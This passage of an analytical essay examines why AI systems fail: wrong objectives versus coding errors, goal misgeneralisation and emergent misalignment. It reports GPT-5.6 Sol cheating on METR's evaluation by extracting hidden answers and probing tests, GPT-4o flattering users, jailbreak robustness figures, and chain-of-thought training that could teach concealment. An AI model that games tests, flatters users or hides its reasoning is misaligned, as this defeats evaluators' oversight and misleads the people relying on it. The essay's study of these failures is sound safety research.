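| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Above $14,200 |

This spread supports Davies's view that robustness depends on developers' effort, since all four were leading models. OpenAI's figure of 59% for Sol doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because the tests measure different things. An attack can succeed on some requests without being universal, and OpenAI used attackers that targeted its own models, while FAR.AI used only public techniques. OpenAI also surrounds its models with classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous content, but the jailbreak tests in its system card cover only the main model. FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor, so Sol's clean result doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak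 that a more determined search would find.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and that finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. Computer Weekly reports that, more broadly, the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI later tested GPT-5.5, a model that came before Sol, and found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied.

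Davies adds that there has been much less progress on models whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are available to attackers, who can remove the safeguards altogether. Independent figures for the newest closed models may also become scarcer. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies might not give AISI access to new models for testing.

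## When is the objective at fault, and when only the code?

Some jailbreaks work because developers trained a language model on an objective that wasn't quite what they wanted. A wrong objective can also cause harm without an attacker, a gap in the data or a weakness in the learner. A coding error that implements a sound objective incorrectly can do the same, and the two look alike from outside because in both cases the system scores well and behaves badly. A programmer can correct the code, but fixing a wrong objective requires somebody to decide what a better one would be.

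### Why better optimisation can make things worse

In reinforcement learning, a reward function supplies the scores that training tries to raise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the method, points out that the agent optimises the reward its engineers implemented, even if they intended something else. When the implemented reward differs from the intended one, a good learner can do more damage than a poor one. Suppose legitimate strategies for some task score up to 100 points, and one strategy in 1,000 uses a loophole that scores 120 and achieves nothing useful. A learner that tries 10 strategies at random and keeps the best has a 1% chance of finding the loophole, while one that tries 5,000 has a 99% chance.

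Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal version. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. Either total is a sum over situations s and actions a:

J(π) = Σ visits(s, a) × R(s, a)

Here visits(s, a) is how often an agent following policy π (its rule for choosing actions) takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward for doing so. If the proxy overvalues one action relative to another, an agent can usually raise its proxy total while lowering the true total by taking the overvalued action more often. Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent can choose any policy, including random mixtures, two rewards that rank policies differently are unhackable only if one of them is constant.

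That covers nearly every reward anyone would write, so we can't use the theorem to identify the dangerous ones. It shows that a harmful trade exists, but not that training will find it or that much will be lost. There is some evidence that training finds such trades in language models. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes work by Gao and colleagues on reward models. As training moved a model further from its starting point, the reward model's score kept rising, but beyond a certain distance a more trusted measure of quality fell.

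### The boat that never finished

The best-known case is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race (OpenAI, *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016). Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass for the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

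The agent trained in the same game it was supposed to play, so there was no distribution shift. It was also skilful enough to time its passes. Circling scored more than finishing the course normally could, so a better learner would have had no reason to finish either.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning a bonus for steps on the way to a goal. Such bonuses can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, which means that they pay for the change in some measure of progress, Φ. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the bonus for a move is:

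bonus = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Let Φ be the boat's distance along the course, and let the reward be the change in Φ. A boat that moves 50 metres forward earns 50 points, and it loses them if it goes back. A full circle earns zero, so this reward would have removed the reason to circle in the lagoon. The game and the learner would have stayed the same, so by the repair test the objective was at fault.

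### Predicting cost to find the sick

A wrong objective can do harm even when the learner takes no actions and has no loophole to find. US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. The industry estimates that they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of these tools using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores in the top 3% for its programme.

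The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. To explain this difference, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and childcare, and to lower trust in the health system. The software did not use race as an input. Any accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the gap in illness, so a more capable model trained on more cost records would have been no fairer.

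Changing the target helped a great deal. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, each to predict a different outcome, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
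| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

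The paper's most prominent figure, a rise in the share of Black patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation, not a retrained model. The researchers replaced healthier White patients above the enrolment threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The rise measures the disparity at that threshold, and the 84% figure is better evidence of what a new label can do.

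Obermeyer and colleagues describe their repair as a change to the data, because they replaced the labels. But the original labels were accurate records of cost. They did not measure need, so the objective was wrong by the rule used earlier for the silent tank detector, whose makers had trained it for accuracy when missed tanks were what mattered. The manufacturer's choice was defensible in that the programme was partly meant to save money, and the software would have been right for a hospital that cared only about next year's bills. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that such programmes do not reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing acute crises.

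### The update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and the chatbot became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

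OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause more fully. OpenAI trains the model on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how memory was handled, and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

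Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.8, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the frank answer's lead is:

0.2 × (1 − w) − 0.4 × w = 0.2 − 0.6w

The frank answer loses its lead over the flattering one once w passes one third. If w starts at 0.2 and each of two changes adds 0.1, the frank answer still wins after either change alone but loses after both, so testing the changes separately would not reveal the problem.

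Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results. Those users seemed to like it. But the test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, so it shared the weakness of the new reward. The results of OpenAI's other tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The objective explains why the model flattered people, but the flattery reached the public because of OpenAI's choice of tests and its decision to override the testers.

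OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company calls it an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, so it doesn't establish how much each change contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Removing the signal or giving it less weight would change the objective. The programmer Willison (2025) called the episode a "personality bug", but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its code calculated the rewards incorrectly.

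### A reversed sign

OpenAI had encountered a real bug of this sort six years earlier. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), its researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices. The researchers had instructed them to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. While reorganising the code, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. GPT-2 quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

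A reversed reward would usually produce gibberish. As in refusal training, the objective included a penalty, β KL, for moving away from the base model, and reversing the whole signal would have turned that penalty into a bonus for unnatural text. But the researchers report that the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty and that training still held the model close to natural language. The likeliest reading is that the two reversals of the penalty cancelled out, which left this quantity to maximise:

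average of −r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_base)

Suppose the base model is 1,000 times as likely to write an ordinary continuation as an explicit one, and the ordinary one earns 10β more reward. Correct training multiplies the odds in favour of ordinary text by e^10, or about 22,000. The reversed version divides them by the same amount, so the model writes explicit text 96% of the time. The reversed code gives the highest rewards to the text that raters dislike most, but the output is still fluent because the penalty works as intended.

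The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt training, the way Toyota workers can stop a production line by pulling a cord.

Another experiment in the same paper went wrong without any reported coding error. The researchers trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, again using people's choices. With 60,000 ratings, the model learned to copy whole sentences 98% of the time for the news articles and 71% of the time for the posts. The raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries, by 84% to 16% for news and 96% to 4% for Reddit. The researchers concluded that the raters had been judging something other than the quality they wanted the model to learn. Copying is easy to check, so raters who looked mainly for copying could work faster. However, the researchers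 judged 29 of 30 of the model's news summaries and 26 of 30 of its Reddit summaries accurate, compared with at most 20 of 30 for any model that paraphrased more.

### What a designer can check and a learner cannot

The learner has no way to distinguish a reversed sign from a poorly chosen target. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, training changes the model in proportion to:

average of r(x, y) × ∇ log π(y|x)

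The last factor is the direction of change that would make answer y to request x more likely, and r(x, y) is the number the reward code returned. The formula does not depend on how the code arrived at that number, so a bug and a bad design that return the same numbers produce the same model. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical agent that gains an enormous reward by exploiting a buffer overflow, a kind of memory error, in its reward function. The agent treats the error as part of how the environment works.

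Designers know what the code was supposed to calculate, so they can ask whether the failure would still have happened if the code had followed their specification exactly. If it would have, the objective was wrong; otherwise, the cause was an engineering error. The repair test needs this extra step because correcting a reversed sign also changes the quantity that training optimizes.

| Case | What the makers wanted | What they specified | What the code rewarded |
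|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Finishing the race | The game's score | The game's score |
| Health-care software | Finding patients with the greatest need | Predicting next year's cost accurately | Predicting next year's cost accurately |
| GPT-4o update | Helpful answers without flattery | A mix of signals that included users' ratings | The same mix, as far as OpenAI has reported |
| GPT-2 story continuations | Positive, happy text | A high score for text that raters preferred | A high score for text that raters disliked |

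The boat, the health-care software and GPT-4o had specifications that differed from what their makers wanted. The specification for GPT-2's story continuations was adequate, but the code did not follow it.

Not all researchers draw the boundary here. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls a reward misspecified to the extent that it fails to match its designer's preferences, and includes bugs in the training environment among the subtler misspecifications. By that definition, the reversed sign was also a wrong objective. This broad definition helps predict what an agent will do, because the agent responds to either fault in the same way, but it is less useful for repairs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from environments with glitches or missing constraints, because the flawed reward usually needs revising and the environment needs fixing. It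 adds that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task.

The boat example shows that the boundary between a wrong objective and an engineering error can be unclear. Suppose the game's designers had specified that each target should count once per race, and a programmer had forgotten to enforce it. The agent would have circled in the same lagoon for the same points, but the cause would have been an engineering error. If nobody had decided whether targets should count more than once, the question of whether the code was wrong would have no answer.

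Even a perfect reward formula can fail if an agent can interfere with the system that calculates it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward tampering and distinguishes it from reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a misspecified reward. The imagined buffer overflow is tampering that depends on a coding error, which rewriting the objective would not fix.

### Bugs that leave the graphs looking healthy

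The reversed sign was easy to recognise once somebody read the output. The effects of other errors are much harder to notice. Bajaj describes one such error in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. The code should correct the KL penalty for each token with that token's own ratio, which compares how likely two versions of the model are to produce it. Under one setting, the code used the average ratio for the whole answer instead. In a three-token answer with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 3, it would have applied 1.5 to every token.

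According to Bajaj, the loss fell, the reward rose and benchmark scores looked plausible while the library was making the wrong adjustments. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with the published specification for the language model DeepSeek-V3. Bajaj argues that no measurement available during training could have revealed the error, but also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as one way to detect it, which weakens that claim. Bajaj also doesn't measure how much worse the affected models became. The plausible benchmark scores might mean that the tests missed the damage or that there was little damage.

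Bajaj groups the TRL error with reward hacking because the training graphs look healthy in both cases. The two faults need different checks, however, and a team that runs only one check will miss one of them. Comparing the code with a specification can catch the TRL error, but a perfectly coded reward model would pass that comparison and still be open to hacking. To find the hacking, the team has to judge the quality of the answers separately, for example by asking people to rate them.

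Coding errors of this kind have also affected leading commercial models. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, discusses an error that Anthropic disclosed in its training of Claude Mythos. About 8% of the model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, were visible to the reward function. The same error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller amount of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

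Some developers keep this reasoning out of the reward because training on it could teach a model to conceal its intentions. If that happens, the reasoning might look cleaner, so reading it would be a poor way to discover the error. Anthropic's disclosure establishes that the exposure happened, but not that the models learned to hide anything.

### Eleven hours or 270?

Tests of finished models have loopholes too, and current models sometimes use them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says the test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

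METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as scoring better by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it counted such attempts.

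| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows. Suppose a model attempts 10 long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 40% if the tester discards those five attempts, and 70% if the tester counts cheating as success.

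Each way of counting makes an assumption about ability. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task. That is fair if the model cheats only when it is stuck, but too harsh if it cheats because cheating is quicker. Discarding the attempts assumes that the remaining tasks are representative. For Sol, this left no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer in a hidden file as equivalent to writing the program. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art.

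Sol's cheating therefore reflects more than inability, because extracting hidden source code takes skill, and Sol used that skill to raise its score instead of doing the task as set. But the cheating doesn't show that Sol could have solved those tasks honestly, so the 270 hours can't be a measure of misdirected programming ability. Testers could find out by closing the loopholes, stating the rules more clearly and running the same tasks again, though METR reports no such rerun. If Sol then solved the tasks, the original problem was misdirected ability, and if it failed, the cheating had concealed a capability failure.

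The fault in the test may also differ from one attempt to the next. If the model can read a hidden answer, the test environment has an engineering error. If the instructions forbid a strategy but the automatic score rewards it, the score is a proxy objective for the task METR set. METR suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often models cheat. None of this shows which training reward, if any, taught Sol to cheat.

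## Which of the cases show a learned goal?

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated skilfully on METR's test. Alignment risk mostly concerns competent failures of that kind. People often read the older cases as competent failures too, but that takes more evidence, because a wrong answer doesn't show that a system had a goal. For example, in *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) introduce the danger of "proxy goals" with a self-driving car that crushes a jaywalker, a tank classifier that focuses on the weather, and a language model so helpful that it explains how to hotwire a car. They blame training data that fit more than one goal, so that the AI selects the simplest.

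### The coin at the end of the level

The standard evidence comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), which distinguishes two ways an agent can fail under new conditions. The agent may lose its skills and do nothing sensible, or it may keep its skills and pursue a goal other than the one its reward specified. Langosco, Koch and colleagues think the second failure could be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents.

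Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that scores. They trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, always with the coin at the far right beside a wall, and then moved the coin to random places the agents could reach. Across ten training runs, the agents consistently tended to ignore the coin and carry on skilfully to the end of the level.

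For comparison, the conference slides by Langosco and colleagues show a capability failure in CoinRun. In this game, a capability failure means that the agent dies or gets stuck before it reaches either the coin or the end of the level. When the researchers changed the contrast of the agent's input images, its skills did not carry over.

Unlike in the boat race, the reward was correct, since only the coin earned points. But during training, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it. By the repair test, the fault was therefore in the data, where the coin's position was spuriously correlated with the end of the level, and a distribution shift exposed this. "It learned the wrong goal" and "it learned from a spurious correlation" are compatible diagnoses,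 because the second explains the first.

Other researchers have repeated the experiment. Armstrong and colleagues tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. That sounds fairly good until one compares it with a crude program that only ever moved right, sometimes jumping, which collected the coin in 55.50%. The coin often lies in the way. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's ability to avoid monsters and lava. They also watched it pass the coin and then jump endlessly against the right-hand wall. (They used a different baseline from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.)

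In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the coin experiment at DeepMind and found that their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. This is stronger evidence that the agent was not looking for the coin than the raw success rate is.

### What the formal definitions require

Any path through a level has at least two possible explanations. The system may be aiming at something, or it may be following a fixed rule, such as "turn left at a wall". Langosco and colleagues, borrowing from earlier work by Orseau and colleagues, call a system that aims at something an agent and one that follows a fixed rule a device. They compare how probable each explanation makes the observed path, τ:

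p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × prior(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × prior(d)

Here R is a possible reward function, d is a possible fixed rule, and each prior measures how plausible that reward function or rule seemed before anyone saw the path. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if the agent earns little reward in the new conditions and p_agent is higher than p_device on average.

The researchers tested this on a 20 by 20 grid. When they moved the goal and a path still led straight to its old position, the method gave a 99.99% probability that the path came from an agent. When a path wandered at random unless it met a memorised route, the probability was 6.7%. The researchers constructed these paths themselves to imitate each kind of failure, so the test checks the formula more than any trained system. They did not run the calculation on CoinRun, and they say that it quickly becomes intractable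 in large environments and that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define.

Shah and colleagues' definition covers any learning system. It requires that the feedback during training was correct and that, in the new setting, the model's behaviour fits some other goal and not the intended one, while the model is still capable of the intended task. They count a model as capable if it would do the task with a better prompt, or with little extra training compared with learning from scratch.

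The CoinRun agent probably meets this last condition. Armstrong and colleagues used their company's proprietary algorithm to find two candidate goals that fitted the training levels, and a person could pick the right one by choosing between two images. They then trained their agent towards that goal for another 100,000 time steps, after which it collected the coin in 71.7% of levels. The standard agent's original training had lasted 2,000 times as long. The company was testing its own product, but the result suggests that the agent already had most of the skill it needed to reach the coin.

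An experiment with coloured spheres illustrates the definition. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that other researchers had trained to visit the spheres in a particular order, often alongside an expert that knew the order. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following the guide around obstacles, even though it could observe the penalties it was accumulating, and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

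The sphere agent failed this way without being designed to, but Shah and colleagues designed many of their other examples to show the effect. They acknowledge that such examples provide little evidence of how often it occurs in practice.

### Applying the definitions to the famous cases

Together, these accounts suggest three criteria for judging that a system has learned a proxy goal. The system must remain competent in the conditions where it goes wrong. It must act over several steps and adapt to obstacles. And a different goal must predict its behaviour better than the intended one does.

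Prediction can give strong evidence about which goal an agent has learned. Suppose an agent reaches 10 junctions where the coin lies one way and the end of the level lies the other, and that with either goal it would take the matching path 90% of the time. If it heads for the end at nine of the ten junctions, its choices are 9^8, or about 43 million, times as probable under the goal "reach the end" as under "get the coin". In the training levels both goals lie in the same direction, so the ratio stays at 1 no matter how many choices we observe.

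| System | Keeps its competence? | Adapts over several steps? | Does a rival goal predict better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, "go right" |
| Tank detector, as people tell it | Depends on the definition | No | Only by renaming the cue |
| Uber's car | No, it lost her path | Yes, in ordinary driving | No |
| Jailbroken model | Yes | Not in a single answer | Unclear |
| Racing boat | Yes | Yes | Yes, "score points" |

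The tank detector gives one answer per photograph, so it can't satisfy the criterion about steps. Langosco and colleagues say that failures of capability are hard to distinguish from failures of goals in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. Shah and colleagues are more permissive, and suggest that image classifiers can be interpreted as having misgeneralised goals, such as "detect rulers" or "detect snow". By their definition, "detect sunshine" could also be a goal, and the detector in the worked example might count as capable of finding tanks, because it retained some information about shape. But calling a cue a goal, like calling it an objective as Liu and colleagues propose, adds no evidence about what the classifier would do.

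Uber's car is an easier case to classify. Its software lost track of where Elaine Herzberg was going and then held back its braking. Nothing in the log suggests that the car had any goal other than completing its route without a collision. Uber's engineers wrote the preference for avoiding false alarms into the braking rules, so it would not be a learned goal.

A gap in the training data explains jailbreaks more easily than a learned goal does. A jailbroken model keeps its competence, and "do what the user says" seems an obvious rival to the intended goal. But a model with that rival goal would also comply with plainly worded harmful requests, which GPT-4 rarely did in the tests by Wei and colleagues. The intended goal, in turn, doesn't explain why the model complies under attack.

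The boat meets all three criteria, but this is not goal misgeneralisation, because OpenAI rewarded it for the game's score. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent with a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward while behaving badly, as the boat did, whereas an agent whose goal has misgeneralised scores poorly on the reward from its training. The boat's exact goal is also unclear, because "score as many points as possible" and "circle in this lagoon" both fit what it did. Moving the targets would help to tell them apart.

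### Is a goal anything more than a description?

Shah and colleagues' definition does not require a system to have an internal representation of a goal or any desire to achieve it. They draw on the intentional stance, the philosophical idea that it can be reasonable to treat a system as having goals when this helps to predict what it will do. They therefore accept much of what a sceptic could object, which is that the CoinRun agent is just a network that turns pictures into button presses and that people add the word "goal" afterwards.

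Still, some descriptions of an agent predict its behavior more accurately than others. "Go right" and "go to the wall at the end" described the CoinRun agent equally well until Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time, as "go right" predicts.

The same experiment also supports the sceptic's view. The agent's network has an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward still to come. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor then moved the agent through the wall. The two parts fit different goals, so it would be misleading to say that the agent had a single goal and acted on it.

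The objection matters most when we want to predict behaviour in untested conditions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because a system with the wrong goal may behave well when doing so serves that goal. Researchers would need to look inside such a system to find out whether its goal is wrong. No evidence of that kind exists for the boat or for most jailbreaks, so in those cases "goal" should not imply planning or concealment.

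*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that researchers also disagree about whether misalignment is a property of goals or of behaviour. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales use the word for goals that are undesirable from a human perspective. Joe Carlsmith uses it for unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives. The CoinRun agent behaved as intended while the coin was at the end of the level. It was arguably already misaligned by Ngo and Bales's definition, but by Carlsmith's it became misaligned only when somebody moved the coin.

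### The chatbot that explained shoplifting

Some cases are hard to classify even when everyone agrees on what the model did. OpenAI used people's preferences to fine-tune InstructGPT, an early chat-style model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. GPT-3, which didn't have that fine-tuning, responded to the same prompt with a list of similar questions.

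Shah and colleagues speculate that InstructGPT saw few harmful questions in fine-tuning. If so, "give an informative answer" would have scored as well in training as the intended goal of giving one only when the question was harmless. When the model then answered a harmful question informatively, it would have been applying the simpler goal, which is goal misgeneralisation.

However, OpenAI had told its raters to prioritise helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness during training, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal. If so, the model did what it was trained to do, and the objective was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings were quite inconsistent, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not, so Shah and colleagues left the case undecided.

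Noise in the ratings makes the question harder than a missing fact would. Suppose 60% of raters would prefer a refusal and 40% would prefer the advice, so the objective looks correct. If training included only five such comparisons, each with a different rater, the advice would still win a majority of them about 32% of the time. When that happened, the objective would be correct if it means what raters generally prefer, but wrong if it means the ratings the model received.

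We can use the repair test only if we know which responses the raters preferred. If most of them preferred refusals, adding harmful questions to the training data would have fixed the problem. If most preferred the advice, adding those questions would have made the model worse, and OpenAI would have needed to give its raters different instructions.

### Outer, inner and trying

Many researchers would ask whether InstructGPT's failure was "outer" or "inner". Shah and colleagues define *outer misalignment* as a mismatch between what designers want and the objective they build, and *inner misalignment* as a mismatch between that objective and the one that best describes the system's behaviour. *Outer vs inner misalignment* instead focuses on the main cause, which may be incorrect rewards in training or the training method's inductive biases, its tendency to settle on some solutions rather than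 others.

Rohin Shah, who co-led the DeepMind paper, argues that sorting failures in this way is often confused. He asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers about an imaginary AI that writes changes to software and earns a reward when a person approves one. During training, people judge every change correctly. Once in use, the AI imprisons people and makes them approve useless changes all day. Most of the researchers called this outer misalignment. He then described a version in which the AI had written useful changes during training only in order to deceive people, and almost all of them called that inner misalignment. But the second story just adds a detail to the first, so the first can't clearly be outer misalignment if the second is clearly inner.

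Nobody ever scored a forced approval, so we can't tell from the training record what the objective was. Every reward the AI received fits both "write a change that a person judges useful" and "get a person to press the approve button". Under the first description, the objective was correct and the AI learned something else, while under the second, the objective was wrong from the beginning.

One of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments has a similar gap. They rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent had no way to tell from the rewards whether colour or shape mattered, so its choice is a failure only if the designers cared about shape and not colour.

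Shah accepts that some cases are clear, including CoinRun and the boat race. In both, a program calculates the reward, so anyone can work out what reward it would have given in a new situation. For other failures, he prefers to ask about the quality of the feedback and the range of the training data. The repair test covers much the same things, but it also has a problem he sees in any search for a root cause, because a failure often has more than one.

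*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) separates what a system is trying to do from how well it does it. It calls an AI aligned with a person if the AI is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant who buys apples because he thinks his employer likes them is aligned even if she prefers oranges. Better knowledge would make him more useful but no more aligned. If these terms apply to the Uber crash at all, it was a failure of competence.

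Christiano concedes that his definition is extremely imprecise, because it's unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI. He also warns against assuming that a system tries to do whatever its training optimised, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction and they don't simply aim to reproduce. For very limited systems, he thinks it may be meaningless to ask what they are trying to do. The tank detector and the CoinRun agent are presumably such systems, because neither can recognise its makers or communicate with them.

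The question makes more sense for a language model, but we may not be able to answer it from behaviour. An assistant who firmly believes that his employer wants apples acts just like one who only cares about apples. The employer could tell them apart by saying that she prefers oranges, because the mistaken assistant would then change his order. The agent that followed the wrong guide around the spheres received comparable information through its penalties, but it kept following the guide. This is some evidence that it had more than a mistaken belief, although it may never have learned to use the information.

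### When narrow training spreads

In recent experiments, language models trained on one narrow task behaved badly on others, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o only on insecure code. When given prompts unrelated to programming, the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity.

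*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that, in control experiments, training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment, and neither did training on insecure code that the prompts framed as educational. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly reports that the misalignment largely disappears when researchers present Betley and colleagues' 6,000 examples of vulnerable code as material for a security course. The model must therefore have learned from the code's apparent purpose as well as from the code itself.

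The results for reward hacking are mixed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found broad misalignment after fine-tuning models on bad advice, and also after reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded bad advice. It found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. Domingues and colleagues cite two other 2025 studies, by Taylor and colleagues and by MacDiarmid and colleagues, as finding that reward hacking did cause broad misalignment. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Domingues and colleagues warn that reported rates depend on the questions asked, the model that judges the answers, and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned.

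A popular explanation is that the training strengthens a persona, a character that the model could already imitate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested this by identifying a pattern of internal activity that was present before fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without harmful fine-tuning raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Together, these results are good evidence that the pattern helps to cause the behaviour. But a persona is a way of responding, and a model can respond like a villain without pursuing any particular goal.

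These models meet the competence criterion fairly well. Domingues and colleagues define emergent misalignment as a change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability, and they check this by measuring capability and coherence separately. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets that induce the effect and scored them on 3,202 test items. Similar models trained on harmless answers to the same prompts showed almost no misalignment, so neither the prompts nor fine-tuning in general can explain the result.

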